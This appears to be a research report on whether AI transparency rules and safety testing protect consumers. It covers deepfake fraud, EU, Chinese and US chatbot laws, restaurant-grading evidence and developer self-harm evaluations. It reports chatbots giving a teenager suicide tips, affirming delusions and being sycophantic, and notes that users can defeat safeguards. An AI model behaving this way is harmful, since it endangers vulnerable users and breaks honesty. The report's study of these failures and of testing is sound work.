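# Do transparency and safety testing protect consumers from AI harms? What the evidence supports

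## The harms, the safeguards and what counts as protection

Governments and AI companies rely mainly on transparency and safety testing to keep consumers safe from AI products. Transparency measures give people information, such as a notice that a customer is talking to a chatbot, a label on a synthetic video, or a published report on a model's risks. Safety testing checks how an AI system behaves in risky situations, before or after release. During 2025 and 2026, the European Union, China and a growing number of US states made parts of both legally mandatory.

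When the EU's transparency rules began to apply, the European Commission predicted in *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) that they would help people recognise AI content and so protect themselves better from misinformation and deception. In the California Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*, the sponsors of a law on chatbots and minors said they aimed to ensure that no child ever again dies because of a chatbot. Both statements are about reducing the number of people harmed, but most of the available evidence is about more immediate results, such as whether a notice appeared or a model passed a test. Several more things have to happen before a notice or a passed test prevents someone from losing their savings or dying.

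### Three kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that other people do with AI tools, and the victim may never have used one. In January 2025 a French woman, whom the broadcaster TF1 called only Anne, described losing €830,000 to people posing as the actor Brad Pitt. They had sent her AI-made pictures of him in a hospital bed and asked her to pay for his treatment. Such pictures are deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely appear to show a real person, place or event. Misuse also includes scams that use a clone of a relative's voice to ask for money urgently, and sexual deepfakes, which falsely show a real person naked or in a sexual act.

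Misinformation is false or misleading content on public matters that AI helps to make or spread, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. A chatbot also spreads misinformation when it repeats a false story in answer to an innocent question.

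Unsafe outputs come from the consumer's own chatbot, which may encourage self-harm, feed a delusion or give bad medical advice. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. His parents have sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, and California's law on chatbots and minors is named after him.

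The categories overlap (Kramer's calls were also misuse), but they differ in who wants the harm to happen, which affects what a safeguard can do. A fraudster has a strong reason to remove a label from a picture. Someone who forwards a false video often doesn't know it is false, and might stop if told. With unsafe outputs, the company controls the product and can change it quickly, but the user may be trying to get the answer that the safeguard withholds. Evidence that a safeguard works against one kind of harm is therefore weak evidence that it works against another.

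### Safeguards, and the tests that check them

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or reduce harm from an AI product. Transparency measures are safeguards that work by informing people, and they differ by audience. Users get notices that they are talking to a machine, and AI labels, which are visible notices that AI made or altered an image, video, sound or text. The public gets documents such as a system card, which is the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, or a web page describing what a chatbot does when someone mentions suicide. Regulators get incident reports and audit findings, some of which nobody else sees.

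Provenance signals are hidden data, such as metadata or a watermark, that mark content as AI-generated. Consumers can learn from them only if someone runs a detection tool and shares the result. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says that its watermarked text will look no different to readers, and it plans to offer a tool that detects the watermark.

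Safety testing before release mostly takes two forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for instance several hundred messages from fictional users in distress, with each reply marked safe or unsafe. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully. Testers often report a compliance rate, the share of responses that meet their own definition of good behaviour, and these definitions vary considerably. After release, developers can keep testing, and outsiders can carry out audits, which test the product on sale or a platform's practice. Lawmakers use "audit" more loosely, often for an outside check of a company's procedures and records, which a company could pass even if its chatbot answers badly.

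What testing is meant to check is a further set of safeguards, and these are the parts that actually stand between a user and a harm:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests.
- Filters are separate programs that scan what goes into or comes out of a model and block some of it.
- Age checks sort minors from adults so that stricter settings can apply.
- A referral is a chatbot's advice to contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person.

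A test protects people only if someone acts on its result. If a red team discovers that a chatbot stops giving referrals late in a long conversation, users remain just as exposed until the developer retrains the model or delays the release, a regulator forces a change, or customers learn of the finding and leave. Only some rules require developers to act on test results. Adam's Law, the California statute named for Raine, requires a risk assessment before release and, in a separate clause, measures that reasonably mitigate any risks the assessment identifies. SB 315, an Illinois law on the largest AI models, will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer followed the required processes, and the statute does not require anyone to determine whether the model is safe.

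### Five links between a safeguard and less harm

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot now refers suicidal users to a crisis line. For that to mean fewer deaths, five things have to hold:

1. The safeguard exists. The referral is in the product, and not only in the announcement.
2. It reaches the cases that matter. It appears for the users at risk, including those who hint instead of using the word "suicide", those who write in other languages, and the 15-year-old who signed up as an adult.
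3. It works when present. The number is correct, the message is clear, and the chatbot doesn't go on to undercut it in the next reply.
4. People or products behave differently. Some users call, or tell a parent, or put the phone down; or the developer, faced with its own figures, changes the model.
5. Fewer people are harmed. The calls lead to help that prevents injuries and deaths which would otherwise have happened, and users don't simply move to a chatbot with no safeguards.

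The chain fails if any link fails, and evidence for an early link is weak evidence for a later one. A statute shows at most that someone must have a safeguard, and a company announcement shows at most that the company claims to have one. A laboratory test can show that a referral appears when it should, but not whether anyone calls. Inferring from an outcome that a safeguard worked is also risky. If suicides fell in the year after a company introduced referrals, the referrals might be the reason, but so might many other changes that year. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with people whom the referrals did not affect.

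Even when a safeguard is shown to reduce harm, the effect can look large or small depending on how it is stated. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 users of a chatbot come to serious harm each year, and a safeguard cuts this to 10. The relative reduction is the fall as a share of the starting risk, which is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two risks, which is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01 percentage points. This means one person avoids serious harm for every 10,000 who use the safer product for a year. Advertisers will probably quote the 50%, and sceptics will quote the 0.01. Neither figure is enough to judge whether the effect matters, because that also depends on how many people use the product. With 100 million users, the safeguard would spare 10,000 people a year from serious harm.

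The overall reduction also depends on how much of the harm the safeguard reaches. Suppose it operates only on accounts the company has identified as belonging to minors, and those accounts make up 40% of the harm, or 8 of the 20 cases. Halving the harm there prevents 4 cases instead of 10, so the relative reduction across all users drops to 20%. Researchers who studied only the covered accounts would still correctly report a 50% reduction.

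### What the main rules require, and from when

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | September 1, 2025 | AI services, online platforms, users who post | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-made content; platforms check for both |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026; annual reports from July 1, 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | AI notice, self-harm protocol, referrals |
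| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Published safety framework, report with each new model, incident reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for machine-readable marks on older systems | Makers and professional users of AI systems | AI notice, machine-readable marks, labels on deepfakes and some text |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | January 1, 2027; most duties from July 1, 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots, chiefly those that admit minors | Age checks, risk assessment, parental controls, outside audits |
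| Chatbot laws in eleven other states | New York and Hawaii already; nine more during 2027 | Chatbot providers | AI notice, crisis protocol |

Article 50 divides its duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They must also tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to perceive the label without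 special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems already on the market in August had a four-month grace period for the machine-readable marks only, which ended on December 2. The whole article now applies to both old and new systems, though content from before August 2 needs no label.

The exemptions matter more for consumers than the fines do. Text needs no label if it has had real human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. By the Commission's reading, the Act doesn't cover a private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media, unless they regularly earn money from doing so. On that wording, a career fraudster may well have a legal duty to label their own fakes. Platforms that merely pass content along aren't bound either, though the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for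 certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, "strongly encourage" them to preserve the marks. Had Anne received her pictures this month, a law-abiding image generator would have put a hidden mark in them, but the senders would have added no label, and the service that carried the messages would have had no duty under Article 50 to look for the mark.

China's rules go further on this point. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. AI services must add visible labels and record the content's origin in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and add their own notice if they find a mark, the user declares AI content, or they detect traces of it themselves. The measures also forbid anyone to remove or forge the labels. On paper, the Chinese rules cover content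 as it passes from its maker to the viewer, a stage where Article 50 mostly relies on voluntary action. This comparison doesn't show how far companies follow either set of rules.

California's SB 243 addresses unsafe outputs from companion chatbots. The term usually means chatbots designed for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship with the user, but the legal definition is wider and depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Some general-purpose chatbots therefore probably fall under it, as the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) argue in *Adam's Law*. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to give notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. They may not let it engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including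 referrals to crisis services, and they must publish details of that protocol. For users they know to be minors, they must also issue break reminders every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of the bill required outside audits and three-hour reminders for all users. Late amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and limited the reminders to users known to be minors, and the bill lost some of its supporters as a result, according to a California Legislature analysis. Starting in July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It won't show whether anyone called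 the hotline, and a rise could mean that more users are in crisis, that detection has improved, or that the chatbot now shows the hotline to more people who aren't in crisis.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI among its supporters. SB 243's duties towards minors applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor. Adam's Law replaces them with a much longer list and requires operators to either determine each user's age or treat everybody as a child. Apps will get the age mostly from a signal that the phone's operating system passes on. For chatbots in a web browser, Eichen and Leong expect the standard to follow draft state regulations that reject a user's own statement of age as proof. Operators that admit children must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. If they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide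 or self-harm, they must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. By default, a child's sessions end after one hour and total use stops at two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

Two provisions in the chaptered text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), bear directly on the five links. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their safety features on representative samples of children and parents to learn whether people can find and use them. Almost no other rule requires evidence about what users do with a safeguard. Outside audits also return, but they examine internal controls and compliance, and the reports stay confidential. The attorney general will give the public a yearly summary. The section that deletes the old duties towards known minors has no start date of its own, so these duties appear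 to lapse on January 1, 2027, six months before their replacements begin.

Safeguards elsewhere in the United States are similar but less extensive. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states, including California, had passed companion chatbot laws by September 1. All twelve require a notice that the user is talking to AI, and a protocol that detects expressions of suicidal thinking and refers the user to help. New York's law came first, on November 5, 2025, and requires the notice at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. The states' other requirements differ. Oregon's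 law calls for clinical expertise to shape what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Connecticut's law is more a product standard than a disclosure rule, because it forbids offering minors any chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

People often cite California's SB 53 alongside these laws, but it does very little about the harms described here. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those that also earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it or face fines of up to $1 million per violation, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. "Catastrophic" means death or injury to more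 than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control over the system. A voice-cloning scam against one pensioner or the death of one teenager falls far below that threshold. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models is more relevant to ordinary consumers because it includes harmful manipulation among its risks, and companies that sign it undertake to report a serious incident involving a single death within 10 days.

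The American rules may not last. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules would override some of them. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the state chatbot laws stand for now. Colorado has already retreated from its broad AI Act of 2024. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law built around notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act would have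 barred states from imposing new risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers, but would not have affected state protections for minors. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a revision in November that would let stronger state laws stand, and the question passes to a new House in January.

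## Why disclosure and testing might protect consumers

The laws described so far are based on the assumptions that AI companies know more about the risks of their products than their customers do, and that harm will fall if customers learn about these risks or if someone checks the products before customers use them. Economists worked out much of this argument long before chatbots existed, and other industries have tried disclosure and testing on a large scale, most famously through hygiene grades in restaurant windows.

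### Why hidden risks persist

Suppose a developer could make its chatbot safer for $2 per user per year, and each user would pay $5 for the improvement. Both sides would gain, but users can't tell a safer chatbot from one whose maker only says it is safer. They therefore won't pay extra for either, and a developer that spends the $2 can't recover it. The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of problem in 1970. It is caused by an information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows something about quality that the buyer doesn't. Reputation, lawsuits and minimum legal standards limit the damage, but careful firms still earn too little from making their products safer.

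Credible public information about safety could protect consumers in three ways. Customers may switch to the safer product. Firms may improve whatever the public is about to see, which protects even people who never read the information, as long as the firm expects enough others to read it. The information may also reach consumers through specialists, when a journalist reports a bad result, a researcher compares products or a regulator opens an investigation. Switching is the hardest of these, because customers have to see the information before they choose, understand it, believe it and have a better product available. Specialists can work through long technical documents, but they need enough detail to recognize a misleading one, and somebody needs the power to make the company change.

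This reasoning fits unsafe outputs better than misuse, because the person who picks a chatbot usually bears the risk of using it. In Anne's case, the fraudsters who took €830,000 from her by posing as Brad Pitt chose the software that made the pictures, and a public ranking of image generators by safety might have helped them find the most permissive one. Customer choice therefore gives the software's maker little reason to protect people like her, so any benefit has to come through regulators, courts or bad publicity. Even with unsafe outputs, some users want a chatbot that refuses less, and they could use safety scores to pick a less safe one.

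Economists have also asked whether the law needs to force disclosure. In a theory dating to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, voluntary disclosure is enough if firms can prove their quality at no cost. The best firm publishes its score to stand out. Customers then think worse of the firms that stay silent, so the best of those publishes too, and so on until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. In practice, this process can stop early. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a grade appearing online. Officials had already measured hygiene in those restaurants, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own tests, so their customers have even less reason to treat silence as a bad sign.

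### How testing can protect people who never hear of it

Testing can protect consumers even if they never see the results. A developer may hold back a release or retrain a model because of a test, and a regulator can turn a test into a standard that every product has to meet. For this to work, the test must detect the hazard people will actually face, there must be a threshold for an unacceptable result, and someone must act on a failure. A developer racing a competitor may have a suitable test and threshold but still lack the incentive to act. A weak test can also do harm if a pass persuades people to rely on the product more than they should.

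The best historical examples come from compulsory standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, cites pesticides, building codes and seat belts. US regulators evaluate a pesticide's toxicity and reassess it as the science changes. California's building code limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and tenants benefit even if they don't know the rule exists. The US road safety agency estimates that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, yet 65% of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws in a 1984 poll. Many more people would probably have died if the government had waited for consumers to demand belts.

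Seat belts are better evidence for mandating safeguards than for publishing test results. In 1968, legislators could require a specific device, and engineers could check that it held a body in place. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to stop a chatbot from affirming a user's delusions, so AI rules instead call for companies to assess risks and take "reasonable" measures.

### What restaurant grades achieved

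In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted for grade cards, and in January 1998 inspectors began giving each restaurant they visited a card for its window. The county had already inspected restaurants for years, so only the publicity was new. This created a natural experiment, a real change in a product or rule that lets researchers compare outcomes before and after the change, or between those it affected and those it didn't.

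Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average inspection scores rose from around 75 to 90 out of 100, and they credited hygiene grade cards with an increase of about 5%. Tax records showed that a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Higher scores might have meant only that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They estimated that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This was more than they could explain by diners moving to cleaner restaurants, so they concluded that hygiene within restaurants had improved.

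*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) concludes that the 20% result does not hold up. Its earlier version, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2017), extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998 as the outbreak passed. As a placebo test, the paper ran the same analysis on neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading and found the same "effect". Many governments copied the grading policy. If correct, the 20% result would be evidence for every step from a notice to fewer people in hospital, which hardly any study of disclosure can offer.

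Jin and Leslie (2019) published a reply under the same title. They still found a decline when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, but it was pronounced only relative to the centre and north of the state, and insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties too. This is possible, since people eat across county lines, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation. The neighbouring counties are also the better comparison because they shared the outbreak. The grades may still have helped. A few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospitalisations, and Ho and colleagues found that designs strict enough to avoid false positives couldn't detect even substantial effects. The health benefit is therefore unproven, but the dispute doesn't affect the finding that revenue changed.

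The evidence from New York is similarly ambiguous. Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* that after the city introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. Compared with the years just before grading, the yearly decline was 8.8% in the city, but it was also 7.5% in the surrounding counties, which had no such grades. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters from those counties benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. The city had also changed how often it inspected, raised the risk of fines and offered more training, and they could not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the grades. The evidence that people noticed and used the grades is clearer. After 18 months, 81% of adults had seen them and 88% of those took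 them into account when dining, or about 71% of all adults.

A grade that people notice can still mislead them. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant received an A, so the grades gave customers little help in choosing between them. In New York, a good score didn't meaningfully predict later cleanliness, and disputes over grades drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. Scores also may not reflect the risk of illness. *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee and found that restaurants with outbreaks had the same average scores as restaurants without them. None of the twelve most commonly cited violations was a critical hazard, and individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92.

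The format of inspection results may matter too, though the evidence is weak. In *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent...*, Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024) compared survey responses from 70 local health agencies. Agencies that used letter grades reported 93% fewer outbreaks, while those that used numerical scores reported about three times as many. Disclosing results, online or at the restaurant, made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that diners find letters easier to understand. But such large and opposite effects in so small a sample probably result largely from other differences between the agencies, and if grades work through publicity, disclosure should have mattered.

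### Food labels, crash ratings and the comparison with AI

Food labeling shows why disclosures need to be checked. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* because advocates of AI transparency often call for "nutrition labels" for AI. They also describe how firms responded to a rule on sesame, an allergen, by listing it on more products, because wrongly listing it is less risky than wrongly omitting it. Companies may warn that chatbots can make mistakes for the same reason. These warnings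 are easy to add, but they can't help consumers choose between products once every product carries one.

Sesame labels and vitamin counts describe things that a laboratory can measure. Car crash ratings do too, since testers run a car into a barrier and record the forces on a dummy. The rating applies to the buyer's own car because thousands of identical cars share the tested design. Even so, Shen and colleagues count vehicle safety ratings among the areas where researchers have documented failures of mandated disclosure.

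AI resembles these products in the way that matters most to the theory, because users can't inspect a model's training, just as diners can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Unlike a kitchen, which stays the same between inspections, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude get new versions several times a year, as Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* notes. A test result may therefore describe a model that the company has already replaced. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user has written, sometimes over weeks, whereas everyone who buys the same cereal gets the same amount of sugar. A model that is safe for most people may be dangerous for someone in a manic episode.

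AI also lacks an agreed measure of hazard. Doctors can diagnose salmonella and laboratories can count it, but researchers don't yet agree on what would count as one unit of harm from a chatbot, or on how to weigh a missed suicide risk against a needless referral that drives a user away. The Tennessee result suggests that even a mature system can produce a precise score with little connection to the outbreaks it should help prevent. In *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI*, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports argues that the usual sequence of finding a defect, warning the public and recalling the product depends on people being able to trace a harm to a stable product and avoid it. According to the paper, AI systems in finance often meet neither condition.

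### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

The California Report bases its case for disclosure largely on the history of tobacco. By the 1950s independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one in 1954 found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The cigarette companies had reached the same conclusion in their own research, but they hid it and paid for campaigns to spread doubt. The first federal warning, in 1966, said only that smoking may be hazardous, and the companies lobbied against anything stronger. Litigation eventually exposed the internal evidence, and in 1998 the companies agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over the next 25 years.

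Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers know the most about their own models, and that outsiders can't respond to risks they haven't heard about. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives. They call transparency necessary but insufficient, and would combine it with independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms after release. They concede that transparency's effects are "often difficult to measure" because they are diffuse and indirect.

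The tobacco story is good evidence that concealment can be deadly, but weaker evidence that a disclosure law would have prevented many of the deaths, since nobody can observe how Americans would have smoked if they had read the companies' files in 1960. The 1966 warning also supports the sceptics, because the industry weakened that disclosure rule before it took effect. California's legislature similarly weakened SB 243 by replacing outside audits with self-reporting.

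Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest attack on disclosure rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. In Shen and colleagues' summary, most people find the large volume of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. US federal home loans come with some 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to stop predatory lending. On this view, lengthening a notice doesn't improve it, and adding another makes people less likely to read the rest.

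Shen and colleagues themselves identify three gaps. They write about laws on training data, such as California's AB 2013, but much of the reasoning carries over to safety:

- The specification gap lies between the goal of a rule and the information it requires. AB 2013 makes developers say whether their data include personal information, but a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their own data needs to be able to query the dataset, and no current policy requires that. Similarly, a parent deciding whether a chatbot is safe for a depressed 14-year-old would need to know how it behaves in long conversations with such children, and a published description of the company's protocol doesn't cover that.
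- The enforcement gap lies between the rule and what companies do. AB 2013 names no enforcing agency, and the likely penalty under California's unfair competition law is at most $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure can also give plaintiffs evidence for a more expensive lawsuit, so a company may rationally prefer to say too little.
- The outcome gap, which they also call the impact gap, lies between disclosure and real change. It stays open if readers don't understand the information, if every product has the same fault, or if firms rewrite the disclosure instead of improving the product.

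Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in testimony to a Massachusetts legislative committee that adding transparency rules could reduce transparency. States define AI differently, and evaluation methods go out of date almost as soon as they appear. If each state demands its own measures, consumers may see contradictory results and stop paying attention. He also warned that heavy regulation could keep safer technology off the market, and cited data from the driverless-car company Waymo showing 88% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

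The warning about conflicting measures is plausible for test scores but less convincing for the chatbot laws that states have passed, because their core duties are much the same. The Waymo example concerns rules that would keep driverless cars off the road or stop them at a state border, and a duty to publish test results is a much smaller burden. The example does show that regulation can lead to injuries, which advocates of disclosure rarely take into account.

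To avoid overloading consumers, Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for experts instead. Rules could require detailed records in a standard format, which journalists, academics and nonprofits would then explain to the public. Another way to avoid overload is to make consumer notices short, rare and well timed. Yelp, the review site, tried this with San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores. The scores were already public, but posting them on Yelp changed where and when diners saw them. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that this reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert that appeared only for the worst performers, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some of them improved. A later section covers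 experiments that test whether labels on AI content work in a similar way.

The two sides partly overlap. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California Report and co-authored Shen and colleagues' critique. Daniel Ho, who led the re-analysis of the Los Angeles grades, also co-authored the critique and advised on the California Report. Both texts recommend disclosures that outsiders can verify, and the objections apply most strongly to long documents that companies write about themselves for a general audience. Expert readers have a better record, but they depend on someone with power acting on what they find. Independent scientists had evidence of tobacco's harms by the 1950s, but the first federal warning did not appear until 1966.

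### Whether consumers look, believe and act

Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covered a nationally representative sample of 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025. About 74% strongly agreed that financial companies should tell them when AI is involved, and 57% said that current laws don't adequately protect them from its risks in financial services. While 46% recalled encountering an AI customer service chatbot, 23% had encountered no AI in their dealings with financial companies as far as they knew, and 16% weren't sure. Consumer Reports thinks the true exposure is probably higher. If so, notices would at least make some people aware of AI they hadn't noticed.

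The survey also asked what would increase trust in a company's use of AI. The most popular answer was a way to opt out of AI-based decisions (53%), followed by independent audits (51%), a simple way to dispute a decision (50%) and public reporting on tests of accuracy and bias (46%). The preference for opting out fits the outcome gap, since a notice that AI will judge a loan application is of little use to somebody who can't ask for a human instead. But these are opinions about banks and insurers, and people who want companies to publish test results may not read them.

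Interviews give a better idea of what people do. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users of tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini at length for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. They didn't mention security or privacy when recruiting participants, to avoid prompting the concerns they wanted to study. When asked why they had chosen a tool, 14 participants named its popularity, 12 its fit with their needs and 7 its price. Seven brought up security or privacy unprompted.

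Ten of the 14 people who relied on popularity also took it as a sign that the tool protected its users better. One man reasoned that ChatGPT is so big that any problem he had would affect everyone else too. This shortcut is understandable, but it undermines the first step in the theory of disclosure. If customers infer safety from size, the largest company gains little by proving that it is safe, and a small, careful rival gets no credit.

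Fifteen participants had consulted official documents about security and privacy, but 13 had only skimmed them and the other two had asked an AI tool for a summary. Eight doubted that the information was credible. Some suspected that the privacy switches in the settings did nothing, and had no way to check. A couple of people felt reassured without engaging with the details. One of them got bored with a privacy policy and didn't fully understand it, but felt "a little bit better" anyway. Gaining trust without knowledge could leave a user worse off if the product is unsafe.

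Interviews with 21 frequent users can't establish how common any of this is, and they covered data protection, not self-harm or bad medical advice. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might read more carefully. But privacy affects every user directly, so people who don't expect to need a company's suicide protocol are probably no more likely to read it than to read privacy information.

Some participants did change their behaviour because of what they had learned. Three had cut back on a tool or given it up because they were unsure about its security and privacy. One man avoided the chatbot Grok after reading articles about how it used personal information. One woman used ChatGPT less, and stopped signing in, after learning that other people's conversations had appeared in Google searches. Both said they were reacting to news about how the products handled people's data, and neither mentioned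 a notice from the company.

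## What safety tests before release can predict

Few people choose a chatbot by reading about its safety, so their protection depends largely on what problems the developer finds before release and whether it fixes them. Developers now publish a good deal about their tests. Since 2025, a few studies have also compared test results with how the same models behaved in real conversations. These comparisons offer early evidence of how far consumers can rely on a good score.

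### How a developer tests a chatbot

Safety testing starts with a written policy that defines bad behaviour. Ruling out instructions for suicide is easy, but the policy also has to cover harder questions, such as whether a chatbot may agree with a user that crisis lines are useless. Staff then write test cases, or collect them from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. A case may be a single message or a whole conversation in which a second AI model plays the user. The developer runs the new model on every case and has its replies scored. Clinicians are slow and expensive, so another model often does the scoring, as in OpenAI's tests on mental health and emotional dependence. Red teams also look for failures that the test cases don't cover.

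According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then took two more steps before deciding whether to release a model. Experienced staff chatted with the model to get a feel for it, which they called "vibe checks". Next, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. Some safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly concerned malicious users. The company used results on invented facts and deception mainly to track progress. Even when a model passes every test, determined users can sometimes defeat its safeguards.

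### A self-harm test in one system card

Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company's policy experts describe a fictional user's personality, aims and tactics. An older Claude model plays this user, and Fable 5.1 replies. Anthropic grades the conversation against a rubric and counts it as appropriate only if Fable 5.1 behaved well throughout. Anthropic also runs simpler tests with single messages.

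Anthropic ran the tests with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. The prompt it used was a near-final version of the one for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product.

| Test | No system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages that may signal risk: harmless replies | 99.3% | 100% |
| Whole conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
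| Harmless questions on the same topic: refusals | 0% | 0.45% |

Much of the protection in long conversations therefore seems to come from the instructions rather than the model. People who use Fable 5.1 through another company's app get whatever instructions that company has written, and Anthropic only encourages these companies to add comparable safeguards. But Anthropic tested without the live monitoring it uses in production, so the finished product may do better than these scores.

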